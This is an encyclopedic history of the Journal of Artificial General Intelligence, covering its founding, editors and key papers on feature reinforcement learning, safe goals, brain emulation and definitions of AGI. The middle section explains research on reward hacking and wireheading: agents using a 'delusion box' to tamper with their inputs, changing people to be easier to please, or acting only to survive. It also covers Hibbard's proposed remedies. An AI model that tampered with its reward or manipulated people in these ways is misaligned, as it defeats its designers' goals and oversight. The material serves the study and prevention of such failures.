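# The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence

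## Why the journal was founded and how it was set up, 2006 to 2012

The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) is a small peer-reviewed, open-access journal that belongs to the Artificial General Intelligence Society (AGI Society), a US nonprofit. Since 2009 it has published research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the journal's usage means general-purpose systems with intelligence comparable to a human's.

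The word "general" in the journal's title distinguishes its subject from most AI research, although general-purpose intelligence was the field's original aim. Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, that early researchers set out to build thinking machines and that their most ambitious projects failed. In the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard, most of the field moved to special-purpose programs for particular domains. JAGI's founders call this larger body of work mainstream AI. Wang adds that calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007, both inside and outside mainstream AI. Some well-known colleagues thus shared the founders' complaint about the move to special-purpose programs, and the founders added a name, a meeting and a place to publish.

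### From a book title to a conference

The journal's name came from a book of chapters by researchers working on general intelligence, which Ben Goertzel was compiling with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics and had gone on to run AI companies. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he recalled that the book's working title was "Real AI", which seemed too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later found that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in passing in an article on future technologies. The book came out in 2006 according to Wang's history of the field, or in 2007 according to the publication list in Wang's *Curriculum Vitae*.

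The meetings had a more commercial origin. Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, had tried and failed to find investors for Goertzel's research. He concluded that the subject needed a higher profile before anyone would fund it. In 2006 the two organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which was free to attend and which they paid for themselves. Around 40 researchers came. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop revealed how many AI researchers had AGI projects of their own but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. He also said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He was recalling, seven years later, an event that had gone well for him, but the response to the next meeting supports his account to some degree.

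That meeting, the first full AGI conference (AGI-08), took place at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. Its organisers accepted 49 papers. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited the proceedings, *Artificial general intelligence, 2008*, which included technical papers and papers on the ethical and social implications of AGI. A second conference followed in March 2009, and the journal's first issue appeared that December.

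### The case for a separate journal

Pei Wang of Temple University, the journal's editor-in-chief, opened the first issue with a two-page editorial, *What Makes JAGI Special* (2009). The AGI Society makes the case for the journal in the aims and scope on the journal's home page, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The society argues that research still pursuing the old goal needs a new label because mainstream AI has turned to "domain-dependent and problem-specific solutions". It also argues that building a general-purpose system poses very different problems from building a special-purpose one, so a journal for general-purpose work should judge it differently. JAGI therefore gives more weight to the long-term potential of research than to its immediate applications.

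A paper need not offer a useful product. But if it deals with a detail of an AGI system, it must explain how that detail relates to intelligence as a whole by addressing the "generality, extensibility, and scalability" of the technique. The aims do not define these words. In ordinary technical use, generality is the range of problems a technique suits, extensibility is how easily new abilities can be added to it, and scalability is whether it still works as the problems grow. A program that only reads handwritten digits would have no obvious place in the journal, however accurate it was, but it might have one if its designers could argue that its way of learning would also serve a larger system with other things to learn.

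Authors only have to indicate a relation, not demonstrate it in a working system, so a well-written introduction could largely satisfy the condition. Long-term potential is also hard for a referee to check, so much was bound to depend on the judgement of the editor and reviewers.

The journal's aims are deliberately open about methods. They cover symbolic approaches, which work with explicit rules and concepts, and connectionist ones, which use networks of simple units, along with statistical, evolutionary, robotic and information-theoretic work and any mixture of these. Goertzel followed the same policy at the conferences, where he wanted to separate the goal of AGI from any one method of reaching it. Mainstream AI also used all these techniques, but Wang argues that a technique requires very different design decisions when it has to work inside a general-purpose system.

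The founders defined their field by its goal, but they had not agreed on what that goal was. Wang acknowledges that the contributors to the book and the workshop had no common definition of AGI. They did agree that researchers should study intelligence as a many-sided whole that applies across situations.

### The first issue

The December 2009 issue was 61 pages long. The entry *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Wang's editorial and three articles, one each by Marcus Hutter, Wang and Bill Hibbard. Wang's editorial and article fill 31 of the pages.

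Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes the result, sometimes receives a numerical reward and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Good methods existed for small Markov decision processes, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of states. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the agent can forget everything earlier. Raw experience rarely meets these conditions. A robot with a camera, for example, receives a stream of images, and a human designer had to decide which features of the images should count as the state. Hutter set out to automate that decision.

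The method starts from the agent's whole history of observations, rewards and actions. A function, written Φ, assigns each history to a state, and histories that are not worth telling apart go to the same state. There are countless possible functions of this kind, so Hutter needed a score for comparing them:

Cost(Φ) = bits needed to record the states + bits needed to record the rewards, given the states + a penalty for the complexity of Φ

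The best Φ is the one with the lowest score. Two extreme cases show why the first two terms both matter. If Φ puts every history into a single state, the states take no space to record, but any pattern in the rewards is lost, so the rewards take a lot of space. If Φ gives every moment its own state, no state ever repeats and the agent has nothing to learn from. A summary scores best when it keeps what helps to predict reward and drops the rest. The score is based on the principle of minimum description length, by which the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest overall description of the data and model together.

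Hutter illustrated the score with a very small example. The agent sees a series of fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. Its reward at each step is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The agent has only one available action, which leaves prediction as the whole problem. The candidate functions differ in how many recent flips they remember. For a run of n flips, with logarithms to base 2, Hutter's formulas give these costs, and the last column works them out for a thousand flips:

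| Flips remembered | Cost in bits | Cost for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2n + 1.5 log n | about 2,015 |
| 1 | 2n + 4 log(n/2) | about 2,036 |
| 2 | n + 12 log(n/4) | about 1,096 |
| 3 | n + 40 log(n/8) | about 1,279 |

Two flips determine the reward, and the function that keeps two scores best. Keeping a third adds states without improving the prediction. Keeping only one scores slightly worse than keeping none, because it improves the prediction too little to justify the extra states.

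Hutter then built a complete agent around the score. It searches for a better Φ by splitting or merging states at random and keeping changes that lower the score. It occasionally accepts a change that raises the score, so that the search does not get stuck. To make the agent try unfamiliar actions, Hutter added an imaginary state with a very high reward and had the agent treat those actions as possible ways to reach it. The article does not test the agent on a realistic task. Hutter wrote that unstructured states like these could handle only very simple problems, and left open how to generate good candidates for Φ and whether even an improved version of the score was the right one.

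Hutter's article is a fair example of the work described in the journal's aims. Its topic, choosing features, is a specialized one, and Hutter connected it to AGI by defining the field's goal as agents that do well in a large range of environments while assuming as little as possible about them. The article also shows how close AGI research could be to mainstream AI, since much of it would have suited a machine-learning journal. Hutter counted reinforcement learning among the established "narrow" approaches and thought it was arguably the one that pursued AGI's goal most directly.

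Hibbard's eight-page *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* examines a problem with that same definition. Measuring intelligence as success in many environments requires adding up an agent's results and deciding how much each environment should count. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. Similarly, a measure that counted every conceivable environment equally would tend to give clever and stupid agents equal scores. Some environments therefore have to count for more, and the bias in Hibbard's title is the advantage this gives to agents suited to them. Hutter, who approached the problem as a designer, accepted as a minimum assumption that the environment has some structure or pattern to find. Hibbard published another paper in the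 journal in 2012, on safe goals for AI systems.

Wang's own article, *Formalization of Evidence*, compared formal ways of representing evidence and was the longest of the three at 29 pages. Wang and Hutter both appeared in the opening issue, though their designs for general intelligence rested on different ideas of what "general" means. The journal published work based on both ideas without choosing between them. Hutter's AIXI is an exactly defined theoretical agent for all computable problems, but no computer can run it. Hutter presented feature reinforcement learning as a scaled-down, practical version. Wang's NARS is a reasoning system that can attempt any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of solving it, and critics have found that standard vague.

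### Editors, board and owner

JAGI was Wang's project more than anyone else's. Wang had written a doctoral thesis on NARS at Indiana University in 1995, taught at Temple from 2001, served on the organising committee of the 2006 workshop and co-edited the first conference proceedings. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the conferences were his "baby" and the journal was Wang's, though people often link the journal with Goertzel, who is better known. Goertzel sat on the editorial board and helped only with high-level strategic decisions, such as a change of publishing platform that Wang proposed and he supported. He put his time into the conferences because he expected more from the informal connections people made there.

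Goertzel also credited Wang with an early decision to put quality ahead of quantity. The journal published little at first. The AGI Society lists volumes for 2009, 2010 and 2012, but none for 2011. For some special issues, Wang brought in guest editors, including Randal Koene and Diana Deca in 2013.

The AGI Society was founded after both the conference series and the journal. The Society's *Governance* dates its first board of directors to September 2011, shortly after the Society was formed as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Goertzel became chair of the board and also headed the conferences' steering committee. Wang became vice chair, with the title of chief editor of the journal, and Hutter and Kristinn Thórisson were among the directors. The Society's *Leadership & Board*, a later list, shows all four in the same positions. The Society also says it has hosted the conference series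 since 2008, but the first conferences took place before it existed, so this can only be true of the people involved.

The Society now owns the journal but gives no date for taking it over. The earliest possible year is 2011. An undated directory entry on Chatbots.org, *journal of artificial general intelligence*, has a different version of the aims, which describes the journal as "supported by" the AGI research community and names no owner. That wording would suit the period before the Society. The online record of Wang's 2009 editorial gives a publication date of 23 November 2011, two months after the board took office, so a transfer around that time is plausible, though neither document proves it.

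### From conference paper to journal article

The same people ran the conference and the journal, so work passed easily from one to the other. Hutter's article is the earliest case. Hutter presented a six-page paper on the same selection criterion at AGI-09, which the Logic List's *2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* announced for 6–9 March 2009 in Arlington, Virginia. The full version, dated 9 June 2009, took up 22 pages in JAGI that December. Hutter used the extra space to build the method up from its parts, with a simple concrete algorithm for each. Hutter also had a companion paper at AGI-09 on environments with more internal structure, and promised to extend it as Part II, which did not appear in JAGI until June 2021.

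Self-programming is the ability of a system to write or change its own programs. It matters for AGI because designers cannot foresee every task a general-purpose system will meet. Thórisson published a paper on the subject, *Self-Programming: Operationalizing Autonomy*, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009). A workshop followed, and JAGI published a special issue on self-programming in December 2012. Thórisson, Eric Nivel, Ricardo Sanz and Wang wrote its ten-page editorial, which dblp lists as *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang also contributed a 31-page article, *Solving a problem with or without a program*.

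## Papers on safe goals, brain emulation and legal status, 2012 to 2014

JAGI published its first article on safe goals for AI systems in May 2012. It addressed a problem that three papers had raised the year before at AGI-11, the fourth AGI conference. Researchers often describe an AI system as an agent that tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The AGI-11 papers argued that such an agent could score very well by this rule while doing nothing its designers wanted.

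### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it alter its inputs before they arrive. They had in mind a robot that learns to reprogram the hardware that delivers its reward. Using the box to raise one's own score is called self-delusion. The older word, wireheading, comes from laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

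A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is simply the reward it receives, will choose to use the box once it is confident enough that a box exists. Let 1 be the highest possible reward, r the average reward the agent expects without the box, and P its estimate of the probability that a box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, since a box would deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would receive a reward of 1 at every step in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice when P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, and the estimate of an agent that explores a world with a box in it will eventually exceed that.

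Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a fixed goal would feed itself the observations that signal success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. They presented most of these results as arguments less rigorous than proofs.

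According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would find ways to control its reward channel. In a paper at AGI-11, Daniel Dewey made the related point that a reinforcement learner will rearrange its surroundings to produce reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers intended.

### Hibbard's two steps

The knowledge-seeking agent was little help to anyone who wanted a machine to do a particular job. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy that would suit many kinds of agent. For example, Hibbard's dogs were out of sight, but Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. That belief rested on a mental model of the dogs, built partly from past observations. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid anything that would spoil the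 model.

Hibbard's agent computes its utility in the same way. In the first step it infers a model of its environment from its history h, the full record of its actions and observations. Each candidate model is a program q that may include chance events, and the agent picks the one that gives the most probable explanation of the history:

q₀ = the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q)

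P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the recorded observations, given the recorded actions. The other factor halves a program's score for every extra bit of length. Hibbard illustrates the probability with a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It would produce the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tossed a fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125. After only three observations, the two probabilities are so close that a one-bit difference in length would determine which program scored higher.

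In the second step the agent computes utility from the chosen model. The model has internal states, which stand for conditions in the world that the agent may not see directly. A history rarely settles what those states were, so the agent takes an average over the possibilities:

u(h) = the sum, over every possible sequence of states z, of P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z)

Here u₀(h, z) is the utility of the history if the hidden states were z, and P(z | h, q₀) is the probability the model assigns to those states.

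Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot refer to the model's parts by name. In Hibbard's design, they instead write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent later matches to something in the model. Until then, a separate training function drives the agent to learn about its surroundings.

### A worked example

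The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden switch that is randomly reset to on or off every fourth step. The agent has one sensor, and each of its actions has three parts: a guess at the switch's next position, a choice of whether to turn on a delusion box, and the reading that the box should show on the sensor. The agent's utility is 1 when its previous guess matches the switch and 0 otherwise.

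During training, the agent can discover that the sensor and the switch are different things. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, the sensor returns to its earlier reading, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. The specification in the utility function then refers to the switch.

With the box off, the agent can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5, so the agent leaves the box off. If the designers had instead scored the guess against the sensor reading, the agent could turn on the box, have it display whatever it had just guessed, and get a utility of 1 at every step, so it would choose self-delusion.

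Hibbard's other example uses a variable that the agent never observes and must work out from two that it does. The agent again gets more utility by keeping its observations accurate, because they make the probabilities in the second formula more precise. Hibbard points out that this incentive depends on chance. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Even in the switch example, the agent needs only one accurate observation after each reset and would lose nothing by running the box until the next reset. The examples therefore show that such an agent has no reason to deceive itself permanently, but not that it will always value accurate observations.

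### Would the agent change its own goals?

Hibbard offered a proof that an agent able to rewrite itself would not get around all this by adopting a utility function that is easier to satisfy. The agent compares possible successors, including its present self, by the utility they would bring, as measured by its current function. If switching to some successor scored strictly higher than staying the same, that successor would have to do better after at least one possible observation, by choosing a better action or a better successor of its own. But the present agent already picks the best available combination of action and successor after every observation, so it never has a strict reason to switch.

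The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The last assumption is the most demanding. Ring and Orseau had devoted half of their paper to environments that can rewrite an agent's code, and argued that a reinforcement learner in such an environment could end up behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Hibbard noted that the result is not specific to model-based utility. An agent would also keep a badly chosen utility function.

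Hibbard acknowledged the other limits. Two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. A specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The method cannot work where designers know nothing about the environment. No known algorithm finds the best model, and even the approximations Hibbard considered needed too much computing for real-world agents. A physical machine can also make mistakes or be corrupted by other agents. In a short note the following year, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) added that the agent needs an accurate model, but argued that inaccurate models cause much simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer is dangerous whatever a person's goals are.

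### Later work on the same problem

A model-based utility function ties an agent's goals to the world but does not specify what those goals should be. Hibbard took up that question at AGI-12 in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which proposed a two-stage design. First, an agent that cannot act would learn a model of the world, including people's values, while human-level surrogate agents dealt with people on its behalf. A second agent would then act, rating possible futures by how well they satisfied those values.

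The problem of delusion could recur in a different form, since the second agent could raise its score by changing people until they were easier to please. Hibbard's remedy was to have the agent judge every future by the values people held when it was created. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but the agent ignores any later change in their values until it learns a new model.

Tom Everitt and Hutter accepted Hibbard's 2012 argument only with a condition, which they gave in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They divided the state of the world into an inner part and a part that records what the agent has done to its own inputs. Hibbard's conclusion requires a utility function that depends on the inner part alone. A designer could easily write one that depends on both, for instance by defining utility as the reward that appears after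 any tampering. Even with a good model of the world, an agent with that function would rate the states in which it has fixed its reward at 1 as the best, so basing utility on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading.

Hibbard replied privately that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from those Everitt and Hutter had defined. The switch example partly supports this, because its specification refers to the switch rather than the reading. But the designer had to choose that specification, and the two steps alone would not have prevented a worse choice. Everitt and Hutter also distinguished direct wireheading from a subtler failure, in which an agent that is still learning its goals shifts the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard had encountered a similar failure in his AGI-12 paper.

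### The brain emulation issue

The journal's other safety papers of this period concerned whole brain emulation, a different route to general intelligence. Whole brain emulation means copying the working structure of a particular brain into software, so that the program thinks as the brain did. JAGI published a special issue on the subject. The issue is dated December 2013 on its contents page, *Brain Emulation and Connectomics* (2013), but the articles appeared in April 2014. Connectomics is the mapping of the connections between nerve cells.

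Koene and Deca edited the issue. Koene was a neuroscientist who ran the non-profit foundation Carboncopies, according to MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). Both editors had contributed to the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*'s *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* (June 2012), which Goertzel edited with Matthew Iklé, so JAGI's issue was a second outlet for a small circle of researchers. It was 194 pages long, more than three times the length of the journal's first issue. Two articles by Sergio Pissanetzky and Felix Lanzalaco, on a mathematical logic for interpreting brain simulations, took up 79 of those pages.

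In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether anything about the technology would predictably make it catastrophic, and what policy might do about it. They concluded that much depends on the order in which the necessary research arrives. If emulation comes early, while processors are still slow, its effects will spread gradually. They also thought, less firmly, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start, though this conclusion varied more between scenarios.

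Computer security matters because an emulation is a program. Anyone with the file and enough processing time can run many copies of it at once, so stealing processing time would amount to stealing a workforce. Eckersley and Sandberg judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

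Their advice on openness turns on the same condition:

| Security of the computers that run emulations | Effect of developing emulation openly |
|---|---|
| Owners can keep them secure | Safer |
| Insecurity is deep and unavoidable | May be more dangerous |

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source code for brain emulation, because they found some arguments that computer security is achievable. If computers are secure, publishing the software lets many groups build emulations and keep control of them, which makes it harder for one group to gain a decisive lead. The risk is that, if computers are insecure, an attacker can use the published software on stolen hardware.

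The recommendation depends on that judgement about security, and it leaves out other AI systems. Contributors to a shared science-fiction setting raised the problem of other AI systems in a forum thread, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. They suggested that if another kind of capable AI arrives first, it could probably hack or enslave emulated people easily. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues directly against the preference for early emulation. Researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without building partial ones, and the post argues that these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

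### Forecasts and legal status

Some of the issue's papers considered whether emulation could come early. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) listed four technologies that it would need: a way to scan the brain, a way to turn the scan into a model, a computer able to run the model, and a simulated body and environment. They were least sure whether engineers could develop minute probes to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology would become cooperative or competitive. Combining these two uncertainties gave them four scenarios, and they thought the most likely outcome was that emulation would succeed and serve moderately cooperative ends. Jeff Alstott's shorter paper, *Will We Hit a Wall?*, dealt with bottlenecks, the slow-moving technologies that could delay all the rest.

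Twelve years on, nobody has emulated a human brain, but their emphasis on gathering data looks sound. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), neither hardware nor algorithms are now the main barrier to better models. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that the first emulations of simple organisms, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years. Eckersley and Sandberg's hope of a gradual transition relied on slow processors, but if computing power no longer holds emulation back, a human emulation may arrive when there is already plenty of hardware to run it on.

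Kamil Muzyka's six-page article, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, discussed legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties under the law, which companies have as well as human beings. Whether emulations should have it is a pressing question because a program that thinks like a particular human being might also be somebody's property. Muzyka discussed emulations together with artificial intelligences, which have no human original whose rights they might claim to continue.

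*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) appeared in another journal, the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which also published most of the AGI community's other safety work from these years. The paper considers animals as well as people, since researchers would presumably emulate animals first. The moral status of such emulations is uncertain, and Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them.

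### The Oxford conference and the other journal

These papers came from a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised its academic side, and it ran jointly with AGI-12. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller (2014) thanked the AGI community for starting the connection and reported that most of the roughly 150 people at the main meeting also attended the sessions on risk.

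The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions and invited two keynote speakers. Nine of the resulting 13 contributions appeared in a special issue of the other journal, edited by Müller. Several were close in subject to Hibbard's article. Roman Yampolskiy wrote about how to stop agents from satisfying their utility functions through worthless shortcuts. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov wrote about an AIXI-like agent that learns values from more mature systems. Goertzel contributed a design for a system meant to keep its original goals while improving itself.

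Müller questioned how far such work could go while nobody knew what form general AI would take, and warned that it risked looking "more like theological speculation than like science". Part of that criticism does not apply to Hibbard's formulas, because they concern a precisely defined agent, but they still assume that a future AI will be an agent with a utility function.

### How much of the journal concerned safety

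Few of the articles in the journal's contents lists are about these subjects. The count below includes an article if its title or abstract shows that it is mainly about the safety of AI systems or brain emulations, the ethics of making or using them, the values they should have, or their moral or legal status. It excludes editorials.

Leaving those out, dblp lists three articles in volume 1 (2009), seven each in volume 2 (2010) and volume 3 (2012), ten in volume 4 (2013), two in volume 5 (2014), six in volume 6 (2015) and two in volume 7 (2016). Of these 37 articles, three qualify:

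- Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*
- Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*
- Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*

Leaving out legal status would reduce the total to two. A looser rule might include the forecast by Eth and colleagues, which considers social effects but is mainly about whether and how emulation will arrive. Under the rule used here, seven of the nine papers in the Oxford special issue qualify, more than twice as many as JAGI published in its first seven volumes.

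None of the eight articles in volume 10 (2019), the first issue of volume 11 (2020) and volume 14 (2023) is on these subjects. The count excludes the second issue of volume 11 because it consists of replies to a single article by Wang, including one by Yampolskiy.

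## Two attempts to say what the field is about, 2014 to 2020

JAGI's founders started a journal for AGI without agreeing on what AGI was. In the introduction to a 2012 book, Wang and Goertzel treated this as normal and wrote that the precise definition was part of what the field had to study. The journal later published two long attempts to say what AGI is. Goertzel surveyed the whole community in 2014 and allowed for several answers. Wang argued for one answer in 2019, and the journal invited other researchers to respond.

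### Goertzel's survey

Goertzel's 48-page survey, *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014), is built around what he called the core AGI hypothesis, that making a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is a different kind of task from making a narrow one. If that is right, combining a chess program, a translator and a face recognizer would not produce a general intelligence, however good each became. The journal's aims rest on the same belief, but Goertzel stated it as a hypothesis that further research could count against.

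He set out several ways of characterizing general intelligence and did not choose between them. A pragmatic researcher might ask how many human jobs a machine could do, and a psychologist might list the abilities that people have. Others start from the body and its surroundings, or from the ability to adapt, which was Wang's approach. The most exact version is the mathematical definition that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007:

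intelligence of an agent = the sum, over every computable environment, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

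Goertzel sorted the designs for AGI systems into four classes:

- Symbolic systems include Soar, which applies if-then rules to the contents of a working memory.
- Emergentist systems are meant to develop abstract thought out of many simple interacting parts. Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the brain's neocortex, is one of these.
- Hybrid systems combine the two, as Goertzel's own OpenCog does.
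- Universalist designs begin with an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, and then try to scale it down.

The boundaries are loose. According to Wang's overview of the field, the developers of ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that uses rules like Soar, describe it as a hybrid because numerical equations control which rule it applies.

Goertzel thought that human-level general intelligence would be fairly easy to recognize. A machine might pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation alone, or a robot might graduate from elementary school or university. He considered measures of partial progress much more controversial. He had already worked on that problem with Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap that drew on developmental psychology and proposed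 seven scenarios as milestones.

### The finishing line in 2026

Goertzel expected cognitive architectures to lead the way to AGI. *From here to AGI*, a roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, described the existing architectures as partly built and poorly tested, and proposed developing early applications in several areas at once, including video games. But the systems that made the term "AGI" widely known were large language models, which came from mainstream AI and learn from huge amounts of text. Wang complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as the same thing.

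Language models can now pass for human in conversation, but this has not settled whether they are generally intelligent. In early 2026, a commentary in *Nature* argued that today's AI already is. Some readers objected in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One argued that a general intelligence must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them, and that language models could not do this even in principle. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the commentary, questions the idea of general intelligence itself. It points out that twentieth-century intelligence testing showed how tempting it is to treat intelligence as a single thing.

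Goertzel's finishing line has therefore been harder to recognize than he expected. Methods developed largely outside the AGI community have also cast doubt on his core hypothesis by producing systems with very broad abilities. A defender could reply that these systems still lack something essential, but saying what they lack would require a definition.

### What a good definition has to do

Wang had been working on such a definition since the 1990s. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) is the fullest defence of it, a 37-page target article that JAGI published online on 19 August 2019. Invited experts comment on a target article, and the author then responds.

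Wang began by distinguishing dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word. By that standard, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing, which is good enough for a referee deciding whether a paper suits a conference. A working definition sets a target for research, and Wang thought a project aimed at "whatever AI researchers do" would end in chaos.

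He judged working definitions by four standards, which he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability:

- Similarity to common usage. A definition of intelligence must fit an ordinary person, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude a program that sorts lists.
- Exactness. It should draw a sharp line and avoid leaning on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking".
- Fruitfulness. It should help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.
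- Simplicity. It should be easy to use, even if the processes behind intelligence are complicated.

These standards can conflict, since a simpler definition may be less fruitful. Wang accepted that researchers would weigh them differently and that there was no objective scale for weighing them. His case for his own definition could therefore persuade only people who weighed the standards roughly as he did.

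### Five ways to resemble a human mind

In Wang's view, every definition of AI specifies a way in which a machine should be like a person. To compare these definitions, he described any agent by its sequences of percepts P (what it takes in), internal states S and actions A. The table shows what a machine should share with a human under each perspective, with examples mostly from his overview of the field.

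| Perspective | What has to be similar | Example | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A | Hierarchical Temporal Memory | Ties intelligence to the human brain |
| Behaviour | P and A | A program built to pass the Turing test | Rules out minds with non-human experience |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Nobody can say which problems need intelligence |
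| Function | The rule that turns one percept into one action | Soar | Separately built functions are hard to join |
| Principle | The rule that turns a whole history of percepts into a whole course of action | AIXI, NARS | One principle may not explain everything |

The function and principle views differ in scale, though their definitions look similar. A researcher who takes the function view can study planning or learning as a separate problem with its own inputs and outputs. A researcher looking for a principle wants a single account of how an agent's entire experience shapes what it does.

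Capability is probably the most familiar perspective, but Wang thought it had an awkward consequence. If AI means solving problems that only people can solve, a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a program solves it, so the field is left with only the problems that no program has solved yet.

Wang disagreed with the many researchers who assume that the five perspectives will eventually meet, either because they all lead to the same place or because each covers one part of a larger whole. He compared them to views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain is a range from one side and a cliff from another, and the two views are not parts that can be assembled. Progress on one goal also need not bring progress on the others. For instance, a perfect copy of a human brain would not necessarily behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and a human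 life.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang's definition belongs to the principle group. He proposed that intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient for the problems it faces. Such a system is finite, so its memory and speed are limited. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, which means that nobody restricts what it may learn or be asked to do.

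Wang used "adaptation" to mean using past experience to deal with the future within one system's lifetime, which excludes evolution. The adjustment must be reasonable given what the system has experienced, but it need not succeed, because the future may not resemble the past.

Suppose a delivery firm has a program that takes ten addresses, compares all 3,628,800 possible orders and prints the shortest route. This program has no intelligence by Wang's definition, because it has a complete method for its one problem and enough time to carry it out. A second program has to plan forty stops within a minute. On the way, it learns that a bridge has closed, chooses a likely detour based on last week's traffic, and then receives a kind of order it has never handled. If it revises its beliefs and keeps working, it counts as intelligent, even if its route is longer than necessary and the first program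 never makes a mistake.

On this account, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang called instinct in animals and computation in computers. He did not think it inferior. In a stable environment, a fixed method is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither works. Intelligence is useful when the environment changes, but not too fast. Wang thought deep learning was poorly suited to such conditions because it had trouble learning in real time from data that arrived piece by piece.

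His reasoning system, NARS, follows quite directly from the definition. If no complete method is available for most problems, the designer cannot supply one, so NARS combines general rules of inference anew for each case. It records how much evidence supports each belief and divides its time among tasks by priority. Because its memory keeps changing, it may handle the same question differently the second time.

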